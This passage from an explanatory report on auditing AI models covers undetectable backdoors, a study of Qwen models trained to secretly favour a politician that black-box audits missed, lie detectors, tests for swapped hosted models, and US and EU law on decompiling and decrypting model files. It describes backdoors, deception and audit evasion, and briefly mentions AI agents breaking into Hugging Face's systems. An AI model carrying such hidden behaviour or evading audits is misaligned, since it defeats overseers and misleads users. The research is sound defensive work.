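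The white-box construction existed only as a proof for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it in September 2026 with two standard Python libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their main test classifier took 64 input numbers, used 1,200 random features and chose between two answers. With the backdoor, it was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean classifier. The secret key flipped 86.9% of its answers, and over 99% after they tightened one setting. Three statistical tests on the weights and three on the classifier's behaviour found no significant difference from a clean model.

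The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it's weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The same six tests found no difference between two clean models, which suggests that they don't raise false alarms, but Collins and colleagues didn't check whether the tests would catch a cruder backdoor. They chose the sizes for convenience, so an attack designed to find the key might succeed. A random false key also flipped about 49% of the answers, so the changes were apparently large enough to scramble this classifier even without the real key. Collins and colleagues also point out that anyone who logged the inputs might notice the same change recurring.

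So a tester who has the weights may still miss a deliberate backdoor. The proofs for testers who can see the weights cover random Fourier features and a simple one-layer network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether they extend to other popular training methods. The hospital's risk depends on whether it can trust the company that trained the classifier, which it can't establish with any test it can run.

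### An experiment with a hidden loyalty

A language model can also have a hidden behaviour without any cryptography. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to secretly favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. Each size of model showed the behaviour in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met this condition. With a different politician, it did so at most once in 100.

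They then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge, trying five fixed techniques at each: asking the model directly, starting its reply for it, starting its private notes for it, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Most of these need more control than an ordinary chat window offers.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate, by technique and model |
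|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model may have a hidden objective | 0% |
| 2 | The model may be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, and what sets the behaviour off | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, and which politician it favours | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and what sets it off | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

These rates come from small samples. Each technique produced 30 replies per model and level, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. All five techniques together produced 150 replies per model and level, which would lower that upper limit to about 2% if the replies were independent, but they were not fully independent because Lamerton and Roger used each prompt three times. A short audit of this kind would therefore probably fail, but the zeros don't show that a long one would.

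Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at the first three levels. At level 5 it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations, depending on the model. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations even before the secret training. Without that original version for comparison, an auditor could easily have concluded that a model had been secretly trained when it had not.

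Examining the training data revealed much more. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones at three different rates, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had another language model rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the conversations in the mixture were harmful, five of the seven that got the top rating were harmful. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. These counts are small, and the check missed many of the harmful conversations, since a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 harmful ones. But one clear example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that more careful attackers might write training data that looks innocent.

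A tester without the owner's help can rarely run this check, even on a model with published weights. Lamerton and Roger tried no methods that use the weights. They expect some of these to work better, because simple detectors that read activations have caught other planted behaviours.

### Whether queries and computing power can replace access

Owners often refuse internal access for fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. These arrangements need the owner's consent, and an owner who consents may still set narrow terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke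 into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Testers would therefore benefit if more queries or more computing power could make up for missing access. Goyal and colleagues used three tasks to test whether this is possible. For each task, they trained a small neural network, the detector, to do the auditor's job. They varied what the detector could see of the target model, the number of queries it could make and the detector's size.

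In the first task, the detector estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the detector was large enough to use them, and a larger detector reduced it by 2 to 10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

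The gap between groups is defined entirely by the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from them. Suppose the hospital's auditor wants to know whether the classifier labels photographs "suspicious" more often for light skin than for dark skin, and suppose both rates are near one half. With 50 photographs per group, counting the labels gives the difference with a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 5,000 per group, the standard error is about one point. The auditor can do this with the encrypted file, given enough suitable photographs.

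The second task was to catch a dishonest owner who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input so that the label changed but the response still looked plausible. They measured success by the chance that the detector rates a manipulated response as more suspect than an honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. With labels alone, the score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger detector rarely helped.

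Access can't be replaced here, although even with access to every layer, the average of about 0.69 is far from reliable. The experiment also assumed that the owner passes on the activations that actually produced the false answer. An owner willing to fake answers might fake activations too, though Goyal and colleagues think it would be harder to fake them consistently across many layers. A tester who runs the model from a file avoids this problem, as long as the program doesn't contact the owner.

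The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The training examples came from conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the results were:

| What the detector saw | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
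| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and making the detector 25 times as large added at most 0.035. The detector scored 0.91 on Gemma from the text of replies alone, but only 0.78 on Mistral.

But these detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training, such as a model denying that it knew something after the user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the detectors did no better than guessing on one kind of lie. More training data often made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason. Even an auditor with access to every layer would be badly wrong to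 report 0.99 as the accuracy at detecting lies in general.

These results suggest that Casper and colleagues are right about some audits but not all. Many queries can largely replace internal access when an auditor is measuring a property of the outputs, such as a fairness gap, but catching a false answer requires internal access. But the first two tasks used classifiers with only five input numbers, and the third covered one type of audit. The researchers could also measure how well each detector worked because they knew the right answers in advance, and an auditor usually doesn't.

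### Which model is answering

Output tests show how a system behaves in practice only if the tester gets the same model as everyone else. Companies that host an open model for others may compress it to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or replace it with a cheaper model, and the tester sees only the replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy, called the reference, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. To measure how similar two replies are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or word piece. It then computes

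$$D = S_{\text{ref,ref}} + S_{\text{host,host}} - 2\,S_{\text{ref,host}},$$

where each $S$ is an average similarity: between two reference replies, between two hosted replies, or between one of each. Suppose replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but a reference reply and a hosted reply agree at only 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources were the same model, $D$ should be close to zero. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups give a value that large.

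With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting compression and watermarks in simulations. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where the rate was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One differed about as much as an entirely different model would have. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this.)

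A difference in outputs doesn't prove that the hosted version is worse, or that anyone meant to deceive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to three unofficial services that offer commercial models, points out that a pass doesn't prove honesty either. The test covers only the prompts that the tester sent.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers who try to avoid detection. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed version. Across four models and two kinds of compression, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve. An earlier study had reached about 98% with the same method when the models were entirely different. Asking models to identify themselves was also unreliable. They often gave their family name, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size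 or compression were right, and a hidden instruction could make them give another company's name.

Cai and colleagues also tried the test by Gao and colleagues on smaller models that had been compressed. It usually detected the change about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' earlier result, in which the test detected similar compression quite well. Cai and colleagues used the shuffling method, which can weaken the test, but that may not explain the whole difference.

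A provider can also send only some queries to the cheaper model. $D$ grows with the square of the diverted share, so if the provider diverts a fifth of the queries, the true value of $D$ is one twenty-fifth of what it would be if it diverted them all. The tester then needs many more replies to detect the substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem with a test on 16 models that also tries to estimate the diverted share. But a provider that recognises test prompts can answer those with the genuine model and everything else with the cheaper one. More replies to the same prompts won't reveal this, so the tester would need prompts that look like ordinary customers' questions.

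Log-probabilities make substitution easier to detect, but a provider can also take them from the genuine model or stop returning them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer, though the provider would have to install it.

All these comparisons need a trusted reference, and an outsider has none for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The tester can notice that this month's replies differ from last month's, but can't tell which version other customers are getting. The hospital's encrypted file is much easier to identify. The hospital's auditor can compute a checksum (a short number that changes if any part of the file changes) and compare it with the checksum of another hospital's copy. If the two match, both hospitals have the same file. But if the company encrypts each customer's copy with a different key, the checksums will differ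 even when the classifiers inside are identical.

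## What a tester may do with a model file: running, decompiling, decrypting

The matching checksum confirms which file the hospital's auditor has, but not what they may legally do with it. Copyright restricts copying and adapting. Separate rules protect technical locks such as encryption. Trade-secret law covers valuable information that a company keeps confidential, and the licence contract may add its own restrictions. An act that is lawful under one of these can still be unlawful under another. We assume for now that the hospital's licence allows it to give an auditor the file.

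The auditor can go into the file in six steps, each more intrusive than the last:

| Step | What it yields | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it in isolation | A working copy that can do no damage | The licence normally covers it | The same |
| Record inputs and outputs | Labels, any scores, running times | Copyright doesn't forbid it, but a contract may | A right that a contract cannot remove |
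| Read its structure | Number and size of the layers, list of possible answers | Copyright doesn't cover methods or ideas | Copyright in programs doesn't cover file formats |
| Decompile it | Readable code, often the weights, and so gradients | Often fair use | Allowed for compatibility and for correcting errors |
| Decrypt it | The same, for a locked file | Usually unlawful without an exemption | Depends on what kind of work the weights are |
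| Modify or retrain it | Suppressed abilities, effects of changes inside the model | May need permission | May need permission, except to correct errors |

A tester should first open an unfamiliar model file on a computer with no network connection and no patient records, because the file can carry malicious code. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which can run commands chosen by the file's maker as soon as someone opens it. Security researchers have found malicious pickle files on public sharing sites. Some newer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and descriptions, so opening them doesn't run hidden commands. If the program won't start without a connection, it probably contacts its owner, and the tester would want to know that before trusting its answers.

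Running a program copies it into the computer's memory, and both US and EU law can treat this as copying that needs permission. The hospital's licence gives that permission. The label-only attacks and the tests with cropping, blur and pen marks need only the first two steps, so an auditor can do a lot before facing difficult legal questions.

### Whether copyright covers weights

A model file usually contains program code and weights. Copyright covers the code if a person wrote it with at least minimal creativity. Whether it also covers the weights is an open question. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a set of recommendations on the law of technical locks, notes that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative AI models.

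The US statute defines a computer program as statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a result. An owner can argue that weights fit this definition because different weights produce a different classifier. The owner can also point out that its staff chose the training photographs, the layers and the training settings.

The argument against copyright in the weights is that a training program computed them and no person chose any of them. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort and expense are not enough for protection. A weight of 0.0213 also looks more like a number that instructions use than like an instruction.

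The case against copyright in weights seems stronger than the case for it, at least for weights that come straight out of an automatic training run. Copyright protects photographs even though photographers don't choose every pixel, but a photographer arranges the scene and has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while a developer can't predict any of the weights. A tester would still be unwise to rely on this argument, because the same file nearly always contains code that copyright covers.

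EU law protects a computer program if it is its author's own intellectual creation. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered a product that changed the values of variables in a games console's memory while a game was running. The court held that protection for programs didn't extend to the content of these variables, as long as nobody could use that content to reproduce the program. The activations of a running classifier resemble these variables quite closely. The weights are a harder case, because they come with the product and anyone who copies them all has most of what is needed to reproduce the classifier.

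The classification has odd consequences for testers in the EU:

| If the weights are | Testing rights in the Software Directive | Protection of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a computer program | Apply | EU rules target trade in unlocking tools and holding them for commercial purposes |
| Another kind of protected work | Do not apply | EU rules also forbid the act of unlocking |
| Not protected by copyright | Not needed | None for the weights, though the lock may also protect the code |

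An owner who persuades a court that the weights are a program would therefore also give testers the rights that come with programs.

### Studying and decompiling

Decompiling translates machine code back into something a person can read. It involves copying the program, so in the US a tester usually needs the defence of fair use. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the person copied and the effect on the owner's market.

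In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had decompiled Sega's games to find out what a cartridge needed to work on Sega's console, then used that information to write its own games. The appeals court agreed that decompiling was copying, but held that it was fair use when there was no other way to reach the unprotected ideas in the program and the person had a legitimate reason for wanting them. *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this to a company that had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a rival product. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

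Unlike both companies, an auditor isn't building a compatible product, so *Apple v. Corellium* is a closer precedent. Corellium sold virtual iPhones, which security researchers used to examine Apple's operating system, and in 2023 an appeals court held that its copying of the operating system was fair use. The hospital's auditor could similarly argue that they have to copy the whole classifier to test it, but that a report of its robust accuracy doesn't compete with it in the market. Publishing the recovered weights would compete with it, and would also weaken the argument that the copying was only for research.

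EU law has specific rules instead of a general defence. Under Article 5(3) of the Software Directive (2009), anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas and principles behind it, but only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that removes this right. UK law has kept equivalent rules since Brexit.

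The leading case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming bought licences for a learning edition of SAS's statistics software, studied how it behaved, and wrote a program that did the same things. World Programming had no access to the source code of SAS's software and did not decompile it. The Court of Justice held that copyright in a program doesn't cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that SAS couldn't use its licence to stop a customer from studying the software in this way, even if the customer's purpose went beyond what the licence allowed.

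The ruling makes recording inputs and outputs fairly safe in the EU, but some cases are less certain. An auditor who measures how often a classifier fails isn't obviously trying to find its underlying ideas and principles, although the article also uses the word "test". Opening an idle file to read its layer sizes is further from the article's wording, because the auditor is inspecting the file instead of watching the program work.

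Article 6 of the directive allows decompiling only when it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with the original. The user may examine only the necessary parts, and may not use what they learn for anything else. An auditor who wants gradients to attack a classifier will find it hard to meet these conditions.

*Top System v. Belgian State* (2021) allows decompiling on another ground. A Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled a supplier's software and disabled a function that didn't work properly. The Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors without meeting the conditions of Article 6. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires, must follow any contract terms on how to make corrections, and may not use the result for anything else. The court defined an error as a defect that makes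 a program malfunction. A hospital could argue that a classifier malfunctions if an invisible change to a photograph alters the diagnosis. Even then, the ruling probably wouldn't cover decompiling the program just to measure how common the defect is, rather than to correct it.

### Decrypting

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The definition of circumvention expressly includes decrypting an encrypted work without the copyright owner's authority. A measure counts as effective if, in ordinary use, people need information, a process or a treatment authorised by the owner, such as a decryption key, to gain access.

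A tester who circumvents a lock can break this law without infringing copyright. In *Corellium*, the trial court ruled that the company's copying was fair use but let Apple's separate circumvention claim continue. The parties settled that claim in 2021. US appeals courts disagree on whether the circumvention must be connected to infringement. One court required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but another did not in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). An owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Deliberate circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, which is relevant to paid auditors.

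A tester who never touches the key may still violate section 1201 by copying decrypted weights from ordinary memory. The tester could argue that the program opened the lock in the normal way, with a valid licence, and that they only copied the result. The owner would reply that the law's definition of circumvention also covers avoiding or bypassing a lock. The owner's argument seems at least as good as the tester's.

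The statute has built-in exceptions, three of which might help a tester:

| Exception | What it allows | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| (f) Reverse engineering | Finding out what an independently written program needs in order to work with the locked one | This must be the sole purpose |
| (g) Encryption research | Studying flaws in the encryption itself | The auditor is studying the classifier, and must first try to get permission |
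| (j) Security testing | Getting into a computer to test or correct a security flaw, if its owner or operator agrees | It refers to access to a computer, and a court may not extend it to a locked file on that computer |

Exception (j) is the most promising because it requires permission from whoever owns or operates the computer. The hospital can give that permission even if the software company refuses.

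The Librarian of Congress can also grant three-year exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One of them covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The tester must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed. They must test, investigate or correct a security flaw in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer. The Library of Congress (2024) renewed this exemption on the Register's recommendation, effective 28 October 2024.

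An audit of the hospital's classifier could probably qualify for the exemption if it looked for adversarial examples that the dishonest clinic might use, since a weakness that lets an outsider cheat the system is easy to describe as a security flaw. An audit of whether the classifier makes more mistakes on dark skin would fit the exemption much less well. The safest plan is to write down the security purpose before decrypting anything and ask a lawyer whether it is convincing.

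The exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. According to the Federal Register's *exemption to prohibition on circumvention of copyright protection systems for access control* (2021), the Librarian has no authority to lift the separate bans on supplying products and services for circumvention. An auditor who publishes a decryption program so that others can repeat the audit may therefore break the law, even though the auditor's own use of it was lawful. A firm that offers to decrypt models for hospitals may also break the law. Exceptions (f), (g) and (j) do allow some tools, within narrow limits.

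### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused in 2024

The gap between security and other kinds of harm led Jonathan Weiss to petition for a new exemption, which would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The security company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported the petition and wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. A group of academic researchers, including some who had proposed a safe harbour for AI testers, joined them. Senator Mark Warner and lawyers at the Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research.

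Three groups objected: an association of app developers, the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They said the proposal was far too broad and might even cover disc players with AI features. They also argued that its supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break, that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, and that Congress and regulators should set the rules for such a new technology.

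The Register agreed with the objection about terms of use. She first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems offered as online services, because the evidence was about those. The supporters had cited research on downloadable models such as Llama-2, but gave no example of section 1201 obstructing it. She then accepted that some parts of these systems were probably under copyright, that the research probably didn't infringe it, and that all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers if it did. The petition failed because companies could close accounts and limit queries whether or not section 1201 existed, so an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problem.

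The U.S. Copyright Office also went through the techniques that researchers had described:

| What researchers did | The Register's view |
|---|---|
| Opened a new account after a ban, or used a colleague's | Valid login details do not bypass a password check, though hacking the check could break the law |
| Slowed their queries to stay within a rate limit | This is closer to obeying the limit than to circumventing it |
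| Sent queries from changing network addresses | Apparently not circumvention, though the evidence was thin |
| Worded prompts to get past filters or safety training | The system seems to process these prompts like any others |
| Fine-tuned a model so that its safety training weakened | Safety training is unlikely to be an access control, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident |

Her reasoning relied on the statutory definition. A user must provide information to get past a password check, while a rate limit only requires the user not to send too many queries. Filters and safety training don't require the user to provide information either, and an almost endless variety of prompts pass through them.

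The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Baidu suspended the accounts of researchers testing its chatbot, so they left the chatbot out of their main study, but they didn't cite section 1201 as the reason. The image service Midjourney banned an author who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Longpre and colleagues said in their safe-harbour proposal that the law discouraged research, but they didn't name a project that section 1201 had stopped. The Register did not demand proof of threatened lawsuits, but she thought the lack of any concrete example was significant when a claim already seemed unlikely to succeed. She also worried that an exemption might suggest that research outside it was illegal when it probably wasn't.

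The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the Register, disagreed with the refusal. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits, but thought it would be circumvention to use a specially worded prompt to extract a chatbot's system prompt, a hidden text that the owner has trained the chatbot not to reveal. NTIA also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared section 1201 for reasons separate from losing their accounts.

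NTIA's second request is more relevant to the hospital. If the Register refused the new exemption, NTIA wanted her to read the existing one for security research as covering at least some research on bias and other harmful outputs, arguing that such outputs could be security flaws. She declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and she wasn't sure the evidence would have been sufficient. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, which would have excluded most of this research anyway.

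This last reason doesn't apply to the hospital, which operates its own computer and can give permission. The refusal is reassuring for people who query hosted chatbots, though courts don't have to follow the Register and some owners still try to use the statute. Masnick and Dark Helmet's *dmca 1201* reports, for example, that Google sued a company that collects its search results, and that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to try again. The refusal offers almost no comfort to someone with an encrypted file, because the definition explicitly includes decrypting, and the Register's findings about passwords and prompts don't change that.

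### The 2027 round of exemptions

The next set of temporary exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In its notice of 28 October 2026, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office reported that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research, so that exemption should continue.

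An exemption is easy to renew if nobody objects. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a request to renew an exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers. Nobody opposed the request, and about two months later the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption. The medical-device exemption drew serious opposition, so its supporters must now submit evidence as if it were new. The hospital's auditor may not need that exemption, but the hospital might if its classifier counts as a medical device and it wants to fix a fault that the audit finds.

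The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including the one for medical devices. Its summary of the proceeding lists Class 8 as repair of computer programs but doesn't give the subjects of all ten, so it's unclear from the summary whether any class covers AI research. Anyone planning to rely on such an exemption would need to check the notice. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first comments, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

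The 2024 refusal shows that testers of locked files would need to identify a particular lock, explain why they must break it, and provide evidence that section 1201 has stopped them or probably will. The phone-app research by Sun and colleagues would identify a lock, but it would be weaker evidence that the law stops testers, because the researchers went ahead and recovered the models. The Register might treat them as she treated the banned Midjourney user, who finished his project anyway. Stronger evidence would come from a hospital that had cancelled an audit on its lawyers' advice.

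### Modifying or retraining

A tester with readable weights can fine-tune the model or otherwise modify it. Copyright owners in the US and the EU control adaptations of their works. If copyright covers the weights, a retrained copy is probably an adaptation, and the tester needs permission, a licence that allows it, or an exception. Published open weights usually come with such a licence. In the US, a researcher who retrains a private copy and then deletes it has a reasonable fair-use argument. In the EU, the right to correct errors might cover retraining a classifier to fix its mistakes, unless the contract has specific terms on this.

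Changing activations while the model runs carries less risk, because the tester doesn't change the stored weights. *Datel* supports this in the EU. In the US, the appeals court in *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) held that using a device to change values passing between a game and its console didn't create an adaptation that infringed Nintendo's copyright.

A retrained classifier also differs from the one that labels patients' photographs. An auditor who fine-tunes the hospital's model and then finds a new weakness has to make clear in the report which version has it. The altered copy should stay on the test machine.

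### Trade secrets and contracts

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret more easily than that of a copyrighted work. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypting the file is one such step. The definition doesn't depend on whether a person or a training program produced the numbers.

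But under the same act, reverse engineering is not an improper means of getting a secret. The Supreme Court had explained the reasoning in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). An inventor who gets a patent must publish the invention and loses exclusive control when the patent expires. Trade-secret protection requires no publication and has no fixed end, so it has to be weaker, and it doesn't stop others from buying a product and working out how it was made.

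The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) has a similar rule. Under Article 3, people may acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that its maker has made available to the public. They may also do so with a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a legally valid duty to limit what they learn. The hospital's program is probably in the second group, so it matters whether its licence imposes such a duty.

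A contract can take this freedom away, though less completely in the EU than in the US. SAS sued World Programming in both places. In Europe, World Programming was entitled to study SAS's software despite the licence. But in 2017 a US appeals court upheld the finding that it had broken the licence, which prohibited reverse engineering. The damages, tripled under a state law on unfair business practices, came to about $79 million.

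In the EU, if a licence forbids a customer to observe and test a program, Article 8 of the Software Directive makes that term void, so it can't create a legally valid duty under the Trade Secrets Directive. But if the weights don't count as a program, the term may remain valid for them, and the auditor could be free to study the classifier's behaviour but not to extract the weights.

In the US, breaking a contract is not automatically theft of a trade secret. The statute counts breaching a duty of secrecy as improper means, but a clause against reverse engineering isn't necessarily a promise of secrecy. A careful owner will put both a ban on reverse engineering and a duty of secrecy in the licence. An owner could also argue that someone who violated section 1201 to decrypt the weights did not get them by lawful reverse engineering. An auditor who had stayed within the law until then could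 face claims under both section 1201 and trade secret law.

### Leaked files and broken licences

Most of these protections apply only if the tester has a lawful copy. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive requires a right to use the copy, and exceptions (f) and (g) in section 1201 require the tester to have obtained the program lawfully. Fair use may fail too. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's source code by making a false statement to the Copyright Office, and the appeals court held that a company can't claim fair use for studying a copy it wasn't authorised to have.

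Under US trade-secret law, acquiring a secret is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. EU law uses a similar test. A researcher who downloads a file labelled as stolen weights can hardly claim ignorance, and reverse engineering the file afterwards doesn't make the acquisition lawful.

The law is less clear once a leak has spread. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Copies spread quickly, and Meta used a copyright notice to have GitHub remove a program that downloaded them. Information that anyone can download may lose its trade-secret protection, as a California appeals court found in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a case about a program for unlocking DVDs that had spread across the internet. Someone who downloads the weights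 years later may therefore face little risk under trade-secret law. Any copyright in the weights would remain, though it is uncertain whether any exists.

A milder version of the problem arises when a hospital breaks its licence by giving the file to an auditor. The hospital's copy is lawful, but the licence doesn't cover the auditor's. If the auditor knew about the restriction, the software company could also claim that the auditor got its secrets from someone who had a duty to protect them. An auditor who had no reason to know is in a better position, but continuing becomes risky once the company writes to tell them.

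The auditor can often avoid this by working at the hospital, on its computer and on its behalf, and taking away only the results. EU law explicitly allows a licensed user to authorise someone else to decompile a program for compatibility. Many licences also let contractors use software for the customer's own purposes. Before accepting the file, the auditor should ask for the licence and check its terms on transfers, contractors, reverse engineering and publication.

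Testers who come across wrongdoing have some protection. US law grants immunity from trade-secret liability to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Neither rule permits a tester to publish a company's weights just because its classifier performs badly.

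### NeuralHash

Apple's NeuralHash shows how much outsiders can learn from a file already on their devices. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would convert each photograph into a short code, or hash, meant to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. The phone would compare the hashes with those of known illegal images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the matching photographs.

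Later that month, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reported finding a version of the model in the system files of ordinary Apple devices, and published a working reconstruction. Others soon used the reconstruction to produce a collision, two completely different images with the same hash. Brad Dwyer, a software developer, then searched more than a million ordinary photographs and found two pairs that collided by chance.

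Apple replied that the reconstructed model was a generic version, not the final one planned for iCloud. It also said it had expected outsiders to examine the software on its devices. Its servers would check any matches with a second, private hash before a person looked at the photographs, so fooling NeuralHash alone wouldn't get anyone reported.

In terms of the six steps, the developers ran the model, recorded its outputs, read its structure and converted it to another format. They apparently didn't need to decrypt it, in which case section 1201 would have mattered little. Apple's licence for its operating system prohibits reverse engineering except where the law allows it, so a contract claim was conceivable in the US. In the EU, the right to observe and test would have covered part of the work. No court ruled on any of this, and another owner might not tolerate such research as Apple did.

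The collisions proved that the version on people's phones had a weakness, and anyone could check them without trusting the person who had found them. They didn't prove that an attacker could get an innocent person reported, which would have required hashes from a database that users couldn't read, enough matching images in the victim's account, and a way past both the second hash and the human reviewers. But outsiders couldn't check Apple's defence, because the second hash existed only on its servers. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, before anyone outside the company could test the two hashes together.

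## Computer-misuse law and the querying of hosted models

A tester who has a model's file can run it on their own computer, but a query to a hosted model runs on somebody else's. Most countries make it a crime to use another person's computer without authorisation, meaning permission from whoever controls the system. A company that opens a chatbot to the public has clearly authorised people to send it questions. It is less clear whether that permission covers questions the company would rather not receive, and what the company must do to withdraw it.

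The permission also has to come from the right party. If the software company hosted the hospital's classifier, the hospital could lend an auditor its account, but the computer would still belong to the company. JOLT Digest, an online publication of a Harvard law journal, describes a US district court decision of March 2026 in which customers' consent was not enough once the company had refused its own. An appeals court has since overturned the decision, though on a different point.

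### Access and damage in US law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984 and now covers practically every computer on the internet. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies two of its offences as the most relevant to people who test machine-learning systems.

One offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding the access one has, and obtaining information as a result. The other is knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Under the Act, damage includes corrupting data or a system, or making either less available. A typical example is deliberately flooding a service with requests until it stops working, which a paying customer can do as easily as a stranger.

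Both offences are crimes, but the owner can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

### How the courts narrowed the access offence

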